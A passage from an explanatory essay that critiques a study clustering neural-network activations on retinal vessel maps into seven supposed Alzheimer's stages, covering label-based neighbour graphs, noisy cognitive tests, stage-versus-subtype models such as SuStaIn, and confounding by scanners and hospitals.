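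They also listed several limitations. The sample was small, and they had not considered confounders such as genetics, or the possibility that other brain diseases leave similar signs in the retina. They had no standard dementia ratings from UK Biobank and no brain scans of these people. The cognitive tests barely covered language or episodic memory (memory for events). They mapped the image regions that influenced the network, but acknowledged that the visual signs behind the groups remained unclear.

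### Two descriptions of the neighbour graph

The clustering itself may have a more serious problem than these limits. LAVA allows two clusters to merge only if a graph links them. In the journal article, Yousefzadeh and colleagues write that the graph links each image to its five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, but they don't specify what the distance is measured between.

Most readers would assume the usual choice, the distance between activation vectors. *Hierarchical clustering with and without structure*, an example from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, finds neighbours using the same data that it then clusters.

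The label-based graph mentioned earlier comes instead from the preprint's supplement, where Yousefzadeh and colleagues write that the distance measures "the difference of ground truth labels". Their pseudo-code is consistent with this, since it computes distances between activations only after building the graph.

The two descriptions don't contradict each other. The preprint's main text has the same wording as the journal article, and both call the method "semi-supervised", meaning that it makes some use of labels. Both versions therefore probably use the same graph, but the researchers could have changed it before journal publication, and only their code would show whether they did.

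If the graph does come from the labels, the distance is 0 between any two patients and 1 between a patient and a control. Each patient's nearest neighbours are then always other patients, so the graph splits into two pieces, one for each diagnosis. No patient can merge with a control unless the software adds a link between the pieces.

The graph would also restrict merges among patients arbitrarily. All 100 patient images are tied at distance 0, so the software has to pick five neighbours for each by a rule unrelated to the eyes. The supplement mentions a stable sort, which keeps tied items in their original order. In that case, every patient image would be linked to the first five patient images in the file.

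An image outside those five could then merge only with a cluster containing at least one of them, so two patients outside the five could not form a pair of their own, even if their activations were nearly identical. Leaving aside any added link to the controls, at most five patient clusters could contain two or more images, whatever the activations looked like. LAVA's patients fall into four groups, which is within that limit, but many other procedures could also produce four.

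### Where the mixed group may have come from

*Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering*, the scikit-learn code for this kind of clustering by Michel, Thirion and colleagues, joins the two pieces of such a graph by adding one link between their closest pair of images. Yousefzadeh and colleagues don't name their clustering software, but they may have used scikit-learn, since some of their terms, such as "ward tree", match its terms.

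Only one link connects the two diagnoses, so any group containing both patients and controls must include both ends of that link. At most one group can therefore be mixed, however alike patients and controls are. Cutting the tree into seven groups guarantees at least six pure ones, and LAVA found exactly six.

If this is what happened, the pure groups are not evidence that the network can tell patients from controls. The mixed group would also be a poor guide to who is at risk, because it would contain whichever images had merged around one similar pair. Other controls who looked just as much like patients could not have joined a patient group.

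Another possibility is that the method merged only clusters that were next to each other in the list of images, as the pseudo-code does if taken literally. That rule suits the chromosome data of Ambroise and colleagues, but not patients. If the file listed all patients before all controls, the rule would also allow at most one mixed group, at the boundary between them, and only if the label graph included a link there. But it seems more likely that the researchers adapted the published pseudo-code without changing this detail.

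If the graph did come from the activations, the mixed group could reflect a real resemblance between some patients and some controls, but the other six groups still look too pure. With an accuracy of 71.4%, the classifier gets about 57 of the 200 images wrong when it has not trained on them. Guessing on all 62 images in the mixed group would account for about 31 of those errors, leaving about 26 in the pure groups. The clustering therefore separates the diagnoses better than the network can for people it was not trained on.

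This is unsurprising because each image was in the training set of four of the five models, and the researchers had chosen neurons that predict these same people's diagnoses.

They also used the labels when comparing clustering algorithms. One criterion was homogeneity, which is highest when every cluster contains only one class. A graph that keeps patients and controls apart would raise that score automatically.

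### How much the order of the groups can show

The diagnoses probably helped to create the pure groups, so the stronger evidence for a continuum would have to come from differences in cognition among the patient groups. The researchers named the groups only after seeing the scores. Any seven different averages can be sorted from best to worst, so an orderly sequence on one measure is guaranteed, and only agreement between measures can count as evidence.

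Some agreement is also guaranteed because patients score worse than controls on every measure, so the AD groups will tend to come after the CN groups. The mixed group will tend to fall in the middle because half its images are of patients. If patients average 5 on the reasoning test and controls average 7, a group of half typical patients and half typical controls will average 6, even if none of them is at an intermediate stage.

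That leaves the order within the three patient groups and within the three control groups. Three patient groups can be ordered in six ways. If the tests are unrelated, each of the other two has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the first test's order, and the chance that both match it is 1 in 36.

A full match would therefore be some evidence that the groups differ in cognitive ability. But the researchers considered several clustering algorithms and report that the test scores fitted a hierarchy better than a flat set of clusters. If the scores influenced the choice of algorithm, the groups' agreement with them is less surprising. The researchers give p-values only for the comparison between patients and controls, and relied on plots for the seven groups.

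The tests are also noisy. Lyall, Cullen and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank*, examined volunteers who retook them about four years later. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and near 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.65 for the reasoning test but only 0.16 for pairs matching. Ageing was not the main reason for the low pairs-matching correlation, which was just 0.17 among 3,598 people who took that test twice in a row.

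Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020), in *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, retested 52 people after four weeks. Across a longer list of tests, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.89, and pairs matching and prospective memory were towards the lower end. These correlations are better than those of Lyall and colleagues, but still modest for a test meant to rank people by severity.

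The prospective memory test has another weakness. People either pass or fail it, and 93.9% of UK Biobank volunteers passed. Patients probably fail more often, but in a small group one person's result can still change the average a great deal.

LAVA has about 1.6 images per patient, so the 18 images in AD-3 may come from only about 11 people and the 21 in AD-1 from about 13. If scores vary as much among these patients as they did among the volunteers studied by Lyall and colleagues, two groups of this size with no real difference between them would still differ by at least 0.9 points on the reasoning test about a third of the time. They would differ by at least 1.3 errors on pairs matching just as often. For comparison, the average reasoning score in UK Biobank was 6 out of 13, and the median number of matching errors was 3.

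### Missing scores

When a person had no score on a test, Yousefzadeh and colleagues filled in the average score among people with the same diagnosis. They say this affected few people. Missing scores are common in UK Biobank as a whole, because the reasoning and prospective memory tests began partway through recruitment. Of the 480,416 people Lyall and colleagues studied, about a third had a reasoning score and 28% had a prospective memory score. These shares may differ among people with eye photographs.

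Filling in averages this way doesn't change the average difference between patients and controls, but it makes that difference look more certain. If a third of the scores are missing, the standard error calculated from the filled-in data is two thirds of what it should be. Counting two images of one person as separate observations would shrink the standard error further.

Every patient without a score gets the same value, which pulls the averages of the three patient groups, AD-1, AD-2 and AD-3, closer together. The method could therefore hide a real difference between these groups, as well as exaggerate the difference between patients and controls.

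### Vessel measures are not outside evidence

The vessel measurements are more precise than the cognitive tests, but they come from the same photographs as the groups. The network received a vessel map, so its activations are likely to depend on how many vessels the map shows. Clustering the activations could easily separate dense maps from sparse ones even if vessel density were unrelated to Alzheimer's.

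The link between sparse vessels and low test scores is more informative, because the network never received the scores. But the link could exist only because patients tend to have both. It would support a continuum only if it held among patients alone, and the researchers don't report testing this.

### Photographs taken before the diagnosis

The selection rule required an Alzheimer's diagnosis after the first visit, and the study doesn't report how long after the photograph the diagnosis came. So AD-3 may not contain people with severe Alzheimer's, even though the group names suggest it does.

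*REVEAL* (Leem, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, used the same UK Biobank data application and found 86 people with good photographs who later developed Alzheimer's. The photographs preceded diagnosis by 8.7 years on average, with a range of 2.4 to 11.6 years. LAVA's records ended in 2019, so its intervals were probably somewhat shorter, but many of its patients may still have had few or no symptoms when they were photographed.

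LAVA therefore infers "severity" from brief tests taken by people, most of whom did not yet have a diagnosis. AD-3 could contain people who were closer to becoming ill, but also people who had always scored lower on such tests.

The time from photograph to diagnosis would help tell these apart. If AD-3 is further along, its members should have received their diagnoses sooner after the photograph than members of AD-1 did. UK Biobank records the dates, so the researchers could have made this comparison without collecting new data.

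Comparing each person's two eyes would be another simple check. A disease stage belongs to a person, so both eyes should usually land in the same group. If images were assigned at random to groups of LAVA's sizes, two images of the same person would match about 26% of the time. The study doesn't report how often they actually matched. A rate near 26% would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the groups are stages. Even a much higher rate wouldn't establish that claim, since a person's eyes look alike for many reasons.

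Strokes could also explain some of the differences. Eight of the 61 patients (13.1%) had a history of stroke, compared with two of the 80 controls (2.5%). This was the only background characteristic compared that differed significantly between patients and controls. Stroke can impair thinking, and it often accompanies disease of the small blood vessels, which may also affect the retina. A group with many stroke patients could therefore have sparse vessels and low scores without being at a later stage of Alzheimer's.

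At 1.6 images each, the eight patients would supply about 13 images, not far below the size of AD-3. The researchers report strokes only for patients and controls overall, so we can't tell whether the strokes are concentrated in one group.

### The random-weights check

Yousefzadeh and colleagues tested whether their critical neurons depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, selected neurons again, and compared the two sets using the Jaccard index:

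$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.008 in one fully connected layer and zero in all the others. The researchers concluded that LAVA identifies neurons that are critical to the network's output.

The check does show that the selection picks different neurons from a trained network than from a random one. If it had picked the same neurons, it would have depended on something other than training, such as where the vessels usually lie in the image.

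But choosing neurons at random would also give a low overlap. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two random sets of 20 have an expected overlap of about 0.002. For sets of 100, which combine the choices from five models, it is about 0.012. LAVA's 0.008 lies between the two. The earlier layers have many more neurons, so random sets of 20 would hardly ever overlap there.

Even retraining a network from a new random start can change which neurons respond to what, so a comparison with a second trained network would be more informative. If two trained networks also had almost no critical neurons in common, the low overlap with a random network would be weak evidence about which neurons matter.

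More importantly, the check stops before the clustering. A network with random weights still passes on some information about its input, including vessel density. Its activations might produce groups with much the same differences in vessel density and test scores, and a graph built from the labels would make most of those groups pure. A test would run the whole procedure on the random network, from neuron selection to the comparison of scores. If its groups resembled the trained network's, the groups would reflect the photographs and the labels rather than anything the trained network had learned about Alzheimer's.

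### New people and later studies

The researchers suggest that LAVA could use a vessel map to place a new person on the continuum. Ward linkage has no rule for this, because it only groups the images it starts with. One could assign a new image to the nearest cluster centre, but LAVA doesn't test that. Rerunning the clustering with a label-based graph would require the person's diagnosis, which a screening test is supposed to help find. The AD score can't be used instead, because it comes from the cognitive tests and not from the eye.

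As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the seven groups. Related studies have measured how well retinal images predict a future diagnosis, and most have found a weaker signal than LAVA's accuracy suggests.

Leem and colleagues tested a large retinal image model on people who later developed Alzheimer's and on controls of similar age and sex. Using photographs alone, the model had a balanced accuracy of 52.7%, a measure that gives patients and controls equal weight. The comparable figure for LAVA is 71.4%. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random control, was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Adding written summaries of each person's health, habits and cognitive test results raised the AUROC to 0.66.

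This does not refute LAVA, because Leem and colleagues used full photographs instead of vessel maps and did not train their image model on the diagnosis. The held-out test set also had only 17 patients. But if the eye contains so little information about who will develop Alzheimer's, 61 patients are less likely to be enough to reveal several stages.

Turkan, Tek and colleagues (2025), in *Early Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Retinal OCT Images*, reached a similar result with a different kind of UK Biobank image, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Their 19 patients were all scanned within four years before diagnosis. Their best network had an average AUROC of 0.62, and 0.65 with a second set of controls. They also cite an earlier UK Biobank study of vessel maps, by Tian and colleagues, that reached 82.4% accuracy, so results for such maps vary widely.

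Detection seems to be easier once people are ill. The review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* (2026) describes a model that used 11 datasets to recognise Alzheimer's dementia. Its AUROC was about 0.93 in internal tests and between 0.73 and 0.91 in others. Patients like these would suit a study of disease stages better, because doctors could record each person's stage when the photograph was taken.

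LAVA's laboratory has since moved away from fixed groups. Leem and colleagues had used sharp cut-offs to decide which people were similar enough to treat as matches during training. In *REVEAL++*, Meidinger, Leem and colleagues (2026) replaced the cut-offs with graded similarity. They argue that distinct subtypes may not exist before symptoms appear, since the disease develops gradually and differently in each person. Ruogu Fang is a corresponding author of the LAVA preprint and the corresponding author of *REVEAL++*.

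Their argument fits LAVA's idea of a continuum but not its division into seven groups. The experiment offers only weak support. The AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.678, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.06 to 0.09. The experiment also tested which form of similarity helps predict a diagnosis, and graded similarity could improve prediction even if the disease had distinct forms.

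## Telling disease stages from disease subtypes

Low memory scores are consistent with both a late stage and an aggressive subtype. LAVA's seven-step continuum rests largely on such scores, so its steps could be either stages or subtypes. To tell which, we need observations that would differ between the two cases.

### What stages and subtypes predict

| Observation | If the groups are stages | If the groups are subtypes |
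|---|---|---|
| Several independent measures of severity | All rank the groups in the same order | May rank the groups differently |
| Patients who are equally ill | Hardly differ, so they mostly belong to one group | Still differ in kind, for example in which brain regions have shrunk |
| The same patient some years later | Has moved to the next group or is still in the same one | Is more severely ill but in the same group |
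| Patients who are hard to assign | Lie between neighbouring stages | Can lie between any two groups |

None of these observations is decisive alone. Agreement between several measures suggests that the groups differ in severity, but an aggressive subtype would probably look worse on all of them too. The measures also have to be independent, because one bad night's sleep can lower the scores on two memory tests taken the same afternoon, though it would not affect a brain scan.

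Comparing equally ill patients is a more direct test of subtypes, but it requires a good measure of severity. If a test measured only severity but was as unreliable as UK Biobank's reasoning test (a correlation of 0.65 between sittings), patients with identical scores would still have about 35% of the original variance in true severity. Researchers could then mistake differences in stage for subtypes.

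### Why one examination per patient is not enough

Suppose brain scans show two groups of patients. Group X has damage only in the hippocampus, and group Y has damage in both the hippocampus and the cortex. The disease may start in the hippocampus and spread, so that everyone in Y was once in X. Or X may have a form that stays in the hippocampus, while Y has a form that attacks both regions from the start. With one scan per patient, both histories can produce the same data, and therefore the same activations and dendrogram. More patients would not help, because the histories differ only in how each person changes over time.

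Ranking by a score always gives a sequence, as it did with LAVA's groups, and more sophisticated methods have a similar weakness. Biologists often arrange cells along a path by similarity, then treat a cell's position as its degree of development. *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* includes a test on simulated cells from four unrelated clusters. A standard program still drew a path through them, and another program then found genes that seemed to change along it. The review *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that such paths depend on the chosen starting point, the sampling and the model's assumptions, and do not establish which cells develop from which.

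A single examination can still provide evidence against one shared sequence. Suppose there is also a group Z with damage in the cortex but not the hippocampus. If damage never heals, patients cannot move between X and Z in either direction, so no single order of stages can include both groups.

### Modelling stages and subtypes together

Young and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SuStaIn (Subtype and Stage Inference) in 2018. It builds on an earlier model in which each measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, changes from normal to abnormal at some point in the disease. Let $S$ be the order in which $I$ measurements become abnormal, and number them in that order. The probability of patient $j$'s measurements is

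$$P(x_j \mid S)=\sum_{k=0}^{I} P(k)\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(x_{ij}\mid E_i)\prod_{i=k+1}^{I}P(x_{ij}\mid \neg E_i)$$

Here $k$ is the patient's stage, the number of measurements that have become abnormal, and $P(k)$ is the same for every stage. $E_i$ means measurement $i$ has become abnormal, and $\neg E_i$ means it has not. The best order is the one that makes the whole dataset most probable. If the hippocampus comes before the cortex, patients in groups X and Y are probable but those in Z are not.

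SuStaIn allows several orders, one for each subtype. If a fraction $f_c$ of patients has subtype $c$, the probability becomes

$$P(x_j)=\sum_{c} f_c\,P(x_j \mid S_c)$$

It also replaces the sudden change from normal to abnormal with a gradual one, measured in standard deviations from the mean of healthy people. Cross-validation determines the number of subtypes.

Young and colleagues tested SuStaIn on an inherited dementia for which they knew part of the answer. Mutations in three genes, *GRN*, *MAPT* and *C9orf72*, cause frontotemporal dementia with different patterns of brain shrinkage. They gave SuStaIn brain volumes from 172 carriers without saying who had which mutation. It found four subtypes, one mostly of *GRN* carriers, one mostly of *MAPT* carriers and two mostly of *C9orf72* carriers. They then compared it with a model that had subtypes but no stages, using the 49 carriers with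 symptoms:

| Carriers matched to the right gene | *GRN* | *MAPT* | *C9orf72* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuStaIn | 13 of 14 | 10 of 11 | 18 of 24 |
| Subtypes without stages | 8 of 14 | 7 of 11 | 21 of 24 |

Averaged over the three genes, SuStaIn was 86% accurate and the model without stages was 69% accurate. The model without stages put nine *GRN* and *MAPT* carriers in a "mild" group with most of the *C9orf72* carriers. Most of these mistakes involved people with less advanced disease. Clustering activations could similarly combine an early stage of one subtype with a milder subtype.

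SuStaIn found three subtypes of Alzheimer's disease, in which shrinkage starts in the hippocampus and amygdala ("typical"), in parts of the cortex ("cortical") or deep in the brain ("subcortical"). Among people with mild cognitive impairment, those with the typical subtype progressed to Alzheimer's at about 2.5 times the rate of those with the subcortical subtype. The rate also rose by about 13% with each further stage. Subtypes can therefore differ in prognosis as well as in where shrinkage starts, so a worse outcome does not establish that a patient is at a later stage.

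The subtypes were harder to recognise early in the disease. SuStaIn assigned 78% of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's to a subtype with a probability above one half, but only 37% of those with mild cognitive impairment. Many of LAVA's patients had no diagnosis yet when they were photographed, so subtypes would probably be hard to find among them too.

SuStaIn still has to assume that patients progress along its sequences, so if the data contain only X and Y, it will place X before Y even if nobody moves from one to the other. Its stages have no fixed length in years. Young and colleagues found in simulations that it can split a continuous spectrum of progression patterns into distinct subtypes. They were more confident in their own subtypes because these matched the genes in one disease and autopsy findings in the other.

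Applying SuStaIn to neuron activations would take some work. SuStaIn is designed for measurements that each move further from normal as the disease advances, but a neuron's activation might rise and then fall. It also works best with few measurements. *Data-driven trajectories of atrophy explain clinical heterogeneity across Lewy body diseases* uses 18 brain regions, and *Data-driven subtyping and staging of ALS* reduces 62 regions to 14 to keep the model stable. LAVA's 700 columns would need a much larger reduction.

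### Following the same patients

Repeat examinations directly test the assumption of progression. *Distinct clinical subtypes of genetic frontotemporal dementia identified using disease progression modelling* treats it as a good result if most people keep their subtype while their stage rises or stays the same.

Both parts of this test are necessary. *Distinct spatiotemporal atrophy patterns in corticobasal syndrome* reports that 98% of follow-up scans consistently fitted its two-subtype model, and 93% consistently fitted a three-subtype model. But the last follow-up was, on average, only about a year after the first scan. Most patients would also have stayed in the same group if the groups were stages that patients move through slowly. Staying in the same group for a short time supports subtypes only if the patients have clearly become more ill in the meantime.

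*The Polynomial Progression Subtype Inference Algorithm* tested an alternative to SuStaIn on 55 people with Alzheimer's, followed for an average of 2.3 years. The assigned subtype was the same at both examinations in 82% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The assigned stage rose in 60% of cases, which was not significantly more than chance (p = 0.063), and fell in 27%. Most of those falls were probably errors, since the brain damage in Alzheimer's is not known to reverse. The test therefore supports the subtypes more strongly than the stages.

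Follow-up can also count against a proposed subtype. *Longitudinal resting-state EEG-based modeling predicts phenoconversion and delineates heterogeneity* used brain waves to divide people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's disease into three groups. By the next examination, everyone in one group had left it, 89.5% of them for a group where most people were at stage 0, meaning that the model detected no abnormality. People should not all leave a lasting subtype, or return to normal from a stage of a progressive disease, so measurement noise seems the most likely explanation. The study reports that, across all three groups, people kept their subtype more often than chance would predict, but an overall figure can hide the instability of one group.

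### Ordered stages inside a trained network

These models use measurements such as brain volumes, whose meaning is known in advance. Evidence that a trained network's own activations can reflect stages dates back to at least 2017, when Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues published *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning*. They trained a network on 30,000 photographs of the retina labelled healthy, mild, medium or severe for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The four labels were used as unrelated categories, but when they mapped the last hidden layer's activations for 8,000 held-out photographs with t-SNE, the categories appeared in order of severity, and only neighbouring ones overlapped.

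They attribute the order to neighbouring stages looking more alike than distant ones. The order can therefore emerge even if the network does not represent time or progression. The training labels already separated the stages, so the experiment recovered the order of known stages and did not discover unknown ones.

Eulenberg and colleagues came closer to discovery in a study of 32,266 dividing cells. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, so its DNA content indicates how far it has progressed toward division. The activations formed a long cylinder on the map, and DNA content increased along its length in finer steps than the labels. A small separate cluster contained damaged cells from several phases of division. The activations therefore reflected both a gradual process and an unlabeled difference in kind. Later, *DeepCycle reconstructs a cyclic cell cycle trajectory from unsegmented cell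 images* used cells filmed and tracked for 33 hours, which makes it possible to compare an inferred order with real time.

The strongest recent test is *DDxBasis*, by Huang and colleagues, because two of its labels each combined several stages of cell maturation. Its images show white blood cells from healthy donors. Three successive stages shared the label "immature granulocyte", and the next two shared the label "neutrophil". The classifier was trained on these two labels and six for other kinds of blood cell, but not on labels for the five individual stages.

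The method leaves a large image network, DINOv3, unchanged and trains 144 small detectors on its activations. It then combines the detectors into a few axes, each with a positive and a negative end. The position of image $x$ on axis $j$ is

$$p_j(x)=\sum_u\big(\pi_{uj}^{+}-\pi_{uj}^{-}\big)\,g_u(x)$$

where $g_u(x)$ is how strongly detector $u$ responds, from 0 to 1, and $\pi_{uj}^{+}$ and $\pi_{uj}^{-}$ are the shares of that detector assigned to the two ends.

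On images that the classifier had not trained on, one of the four axes ordered the five stages with a rank correlation of 0.87. Separating the two labels could produce much of this correlation, because the labels already divide the first three stages from the last two. If the five stages were equally common, an axis that separated the labels perfectly but ordered cells at random within each label would reach about 0.73. An axis that ordered all five stages perfectly would reach 0.98, the highest value possible when many cells share a stage.

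The result within the immature class is more informative because all the cells in it share one label. Position along the same axis had a correlation of 0.64 with the class's three stages, while the classifier's choice between "immature granulocyte" and "neutrophil" had a correlation of only 0.06 with stage. The activations therefore contained information about stage order that the output did not show, and clustering activations relies on such information.

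The classifier's mistakes also fit a continuous process. Of the 96 errors Huang and colleagues examined in which it confused the two labels, 88 involved cells from the two stages on either side of the boundary. They also edited images to move cells along the axis and used a separate model to estimate the cells' maturity. The estimate changed about as much as it does between real cells the same distance apart, while edits in random directions had little effect.

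In a second dataset, of bone-marrow cells, Huang and colleagues tested rare subtypes by merging each one into a similar, much more common type before training. The table gives the AUROC with which a single axis separated the two:

| Rare cells and the common type they resemble | Images of the rare cells | Merged labels | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairy cells, lymphocytes | 409 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
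| Immature lymphocytes, mature lymphocytes | 65 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Promyelocytes with bundles of rods, ordinary promyelocytes | 47 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The rare subtypes remained separable, but Huang and colleagues used the hidden labels of the training images to choose the axis and direction for each one. Without those labels, an analyst would not know which axis to inspect to find the subtypes.

These subtypes might not form clusters either. If positions on the axis follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 means the averages are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Lymphocytes outnumber hairy cells 64 to 1, so the hairy cells would only slightly thicken one end of the lymphocytes' curve. If a doctor reviewed the cells beyond a cutoff that 5% of lymphocytes exceed, they would see about a third of the hairy cells, but only about one in ten of the reviewed cells would be a hairy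 cell. Ward linkage would be very unlikely to isolate the hairy cells.

*DDxBasis* therefore supports the idea that a network trained on broad labels can contain information about both stages and subtypes, but it does not show that clustering would recover either. Its axes also differ from raw activations because they are trained to be distinct from one another and consistent between runs.

The order may not come from learning the two labels. DINOv3 was trained on ordinary photographs before Huang and colleagues used it, and it may already produce similar activations for cells that look alike. One could check this by training the detectors on labels unrelated to maturation and looking for the same order. LAVA's network also started from pre-trained weights, so the same question applies to its groups. Nobody has established that the stages of Alzheimer's are visible in the vessels of the eye,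 as the stages of a blood cell are under a microscope.

### When severity hides the subtypes

Even if activations reflect both stage and subtype, clustering may reveal only the stage. Suppose advancing disease changes each of 700 activations by 1, while two subtypes differ by 2 on 50 of them. The squared distance is then 700 between an early and a late patient of the same subtype, but 200 between two patients at the same stage with different subtypes. If the groups are of similar size, the top split in a Ward tree will separate early from late patients.

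Koorn (2024) seems to have met this problem with brain volumes in the Delft thesis *Clustering of individuals with dementia based on MRI features*. Koorn used Ward linkage to cluster 297 people with Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or a related language disorder, looking for subtypes and overlaps between diseases, but the two main clusters appeared to be an earlier and a later stage. The 90 people in the first cluster had little shrinkage outside the hippocampus, while the 207 in the second had widespread shrinkage and did worse in every area of cognition tested except language.

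Clustering 1,375 people from American clinics gave a similar split, and the group with more shrinkage had more severe dementia ratings. This is better evidence for stages than the brain volumes alone, because doctors' ratings are a separate measure of severity. But the people with more shrinkage were two years younger on average. An aggressive form of disease that starts earlier could produce the same pattern, and there were no repeat scans to show whether people moved from one cluster to the other.

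Koorn then reduced the volumes of smaller brain regions to 18 principal components. Clusters based on all 18 still differed mainly in the amount of shrinkage. Without the first component, the clusters no longer differed mainly in severity, and the diagnoses were distributed more unevenly between them. Removing the first component could also help when clustering activations, but it is a crude method. If one subtype is usually more severe, that component will contain information about both severity and subtype, so removing it will discard part of the difference between subtypes.

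Cutting the original tree into four clusters produced two that looked like early and late disease. A third showed damage to the temporal lobe and hippocampus, and the fourth showed damage in other parts of the cortex but a relatively healthy hippocampus. Koorn argues that the last two are unlikely to be successive stages, because the damage in one would not develop into the pattern of the other. A single cut can therefore produce both stages and subtypes.

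The four-cluster solution, which contained the clusters that looked most like subtypes, was also less reproducible than the two-cluster solution. Koorn assigned the American patients to the original clusters, then compared the result with clustering those patients from scratch. Agreement between the two groupings was 0.44 with two clusters and 0.20 with four, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

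### When a continuous score works better

If patients differ mainly in severity, with no gaps between them, a severity score describes them better than groups do. Splitting evenly spread scores into two equal groups discards a quarter of their variance, so a study would need about a third more patients to detect the same weak association. With seven equal groups the loss is only 2%, but the boundaries are still arbitrary.

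Ordered labels make a score easy to obtain. *Monte Carlo dropout increases model repeatability* (2021) averages the possible grades, weighted by the probabilities that a classifier gives them:

$$s=\sum_k k\,p_k$$

If an image has a probability of 0.1 for grade 0, 0.6 for grade 1 and 0.3 for grade 2, its score is 1.2. Such a score may be inaccurate between the grades. In *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels* (2023), one type of network compared each image with typical images of the lowest grade. It ranked images by severity fairly well, but its scores did not match experts' finer ratings, especially at the extremes. The same difference in score may therefore represent different amounts of change in the disease.

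A classifier trained only on patients and controls has no grades to average. Its output may be a poor substitute, since the figure of 0.06 in *DDxBasis* suggests that an output can miss an order present in the activations. An analyst could instead use the first principal component of the patients' activations, then test it against severity measures that were not used to choose it.

Repeat scans allow a more direct approach. *Learning Disease State from Noisy Ordinal Disease Progression Labels* (2025) trains a network on pairs of scans labelled better, stable or worse. The network learns to give each scan a continuous score, even though the labels only describe change within a pair. This ties the score to progression rather than to differences between people.

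A single score cannot represent subtypes that take different courses. A patient with damage only in the hippocampus and one with damage only in the cortex could have the same score but need different care. If the subtypes pass the equal-severity and follow-up tests, it makes sense to report each patient's subtype and stage within it, as SuStaIn does. Otherwise, a single score with a margin of error is safer.

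## Groups produced by age, scanner, hospital or other features unrelated to the disease

A cluster can reflect a property of the disease, such as its stage or subtype, but it can also come from a confounder, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the camera. A dendrogram does not show which of these produced the cluster.

### How a confounder forms a cluster

A confounder can determine the top split of the tree in the same way as disease severity, by shifting many activations a little. Suppose a clinic photographs half its patients with a new camera, which changes 300 of the 700 activations by 0.5, while two forms of the disease differ by 1 on 50 other activations. If each camera is used for equal numbers of patients with each form, a difference in camera adds 75 to the squared distance between two patients and a difference in form adds 50, so the top split will separate patients by camera.

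A confounder can produce clusters without affecting the diagnosis. In the invented network with three hidden neurons, the score was half of neuron 1, plus all of neuron 2, plus half of neuron 3. If a new camera raises neuron 2 by 1 and lowers the other two by 1, the score stays the same, but the patient's activation vector moves by about 1.7. A classifier could therefore be equally accurate with both cameras even though its activations form a separate cluster for each.

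Training may weaken such effects. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that deep networks learn to ignore properties irrelevant to their task, so clustering their activations can miss failures caused by how an image was taken. But training doesn't push a network to ignore the hospital if the hospital helps to predict the label. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the hospital is predictive when one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones.

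### Hospitals and scanners

Some of the clearest measurements come from pathology, where laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it with different equipment. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, collected 2,000 small images of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. They ran the images through ten large general-purpose pathology networks and looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each activation vector. Their robustness index is

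$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

counted over all images. Nine of the ten networks scored below 1, so an image's neighbours were more likely to share its medical centre than its cancer type. For a network called Phikon-v2, the index was 0.74. A simple classifier using its activations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. On a t-SNE map, the images formed almost perfect clusters by centre. The neighbour counts use the full activation vectors, so this is not just an effect of the map.

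Differences between centres also caused diagnostic errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the same centre as the image more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Later work uses a different index. It counts only neighbours that match on either biological class (cancer type or tissue class) or hospital, but not both, and gives the share that match on biological class. A score of 0.5 means that the two have equal influence. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 networks. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the activations for hospital did not fully prevent accuracy from dropping between hospitals.

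Retraining on matched images works better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses tissue samples stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. The network learns to match a spot under one stain and scanner with the same spot under another. The incorrect candidates all have the same stain and scanner as the correct one, so recognising either doesn't help. Across seven networks, the newer index rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, while accuracy in recognising tissue classes hardly changed. The index also determined when to stop training, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on fresh data. But the networks also got better at matching spots across scanners not used in training. Even at 0.9, one in ten of the counted neighbours comes from the same hospital but a different class.

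CT scans allow an even cleaner test, because software can reconstruct the same scan with a "soft" or a "hard" setting, and any difference between the two images is technical. Pan, Seeböck and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement of Biological and Technical Factors via Latent Space Rotation*, clustered small patches of lung by the activations of a network trained to compress and rebuild them. The same patch could end up in different clusters depending on the setting.

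Their remedy leaves the network unchanged. To estimate the directions in which the settings move the activation vectors, they compare pairs of patches that show the same place under different settings with pairs that show different places under the same setting. They then remove those directions before clustering. Agreement between the clusters from soft and hard images rose by about 19% on average. A retinal study could try this with photographs of the same eyes from two cameras, but ordinary patient records seldom contain such pairs.

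### Age, sex and repeated images of one person

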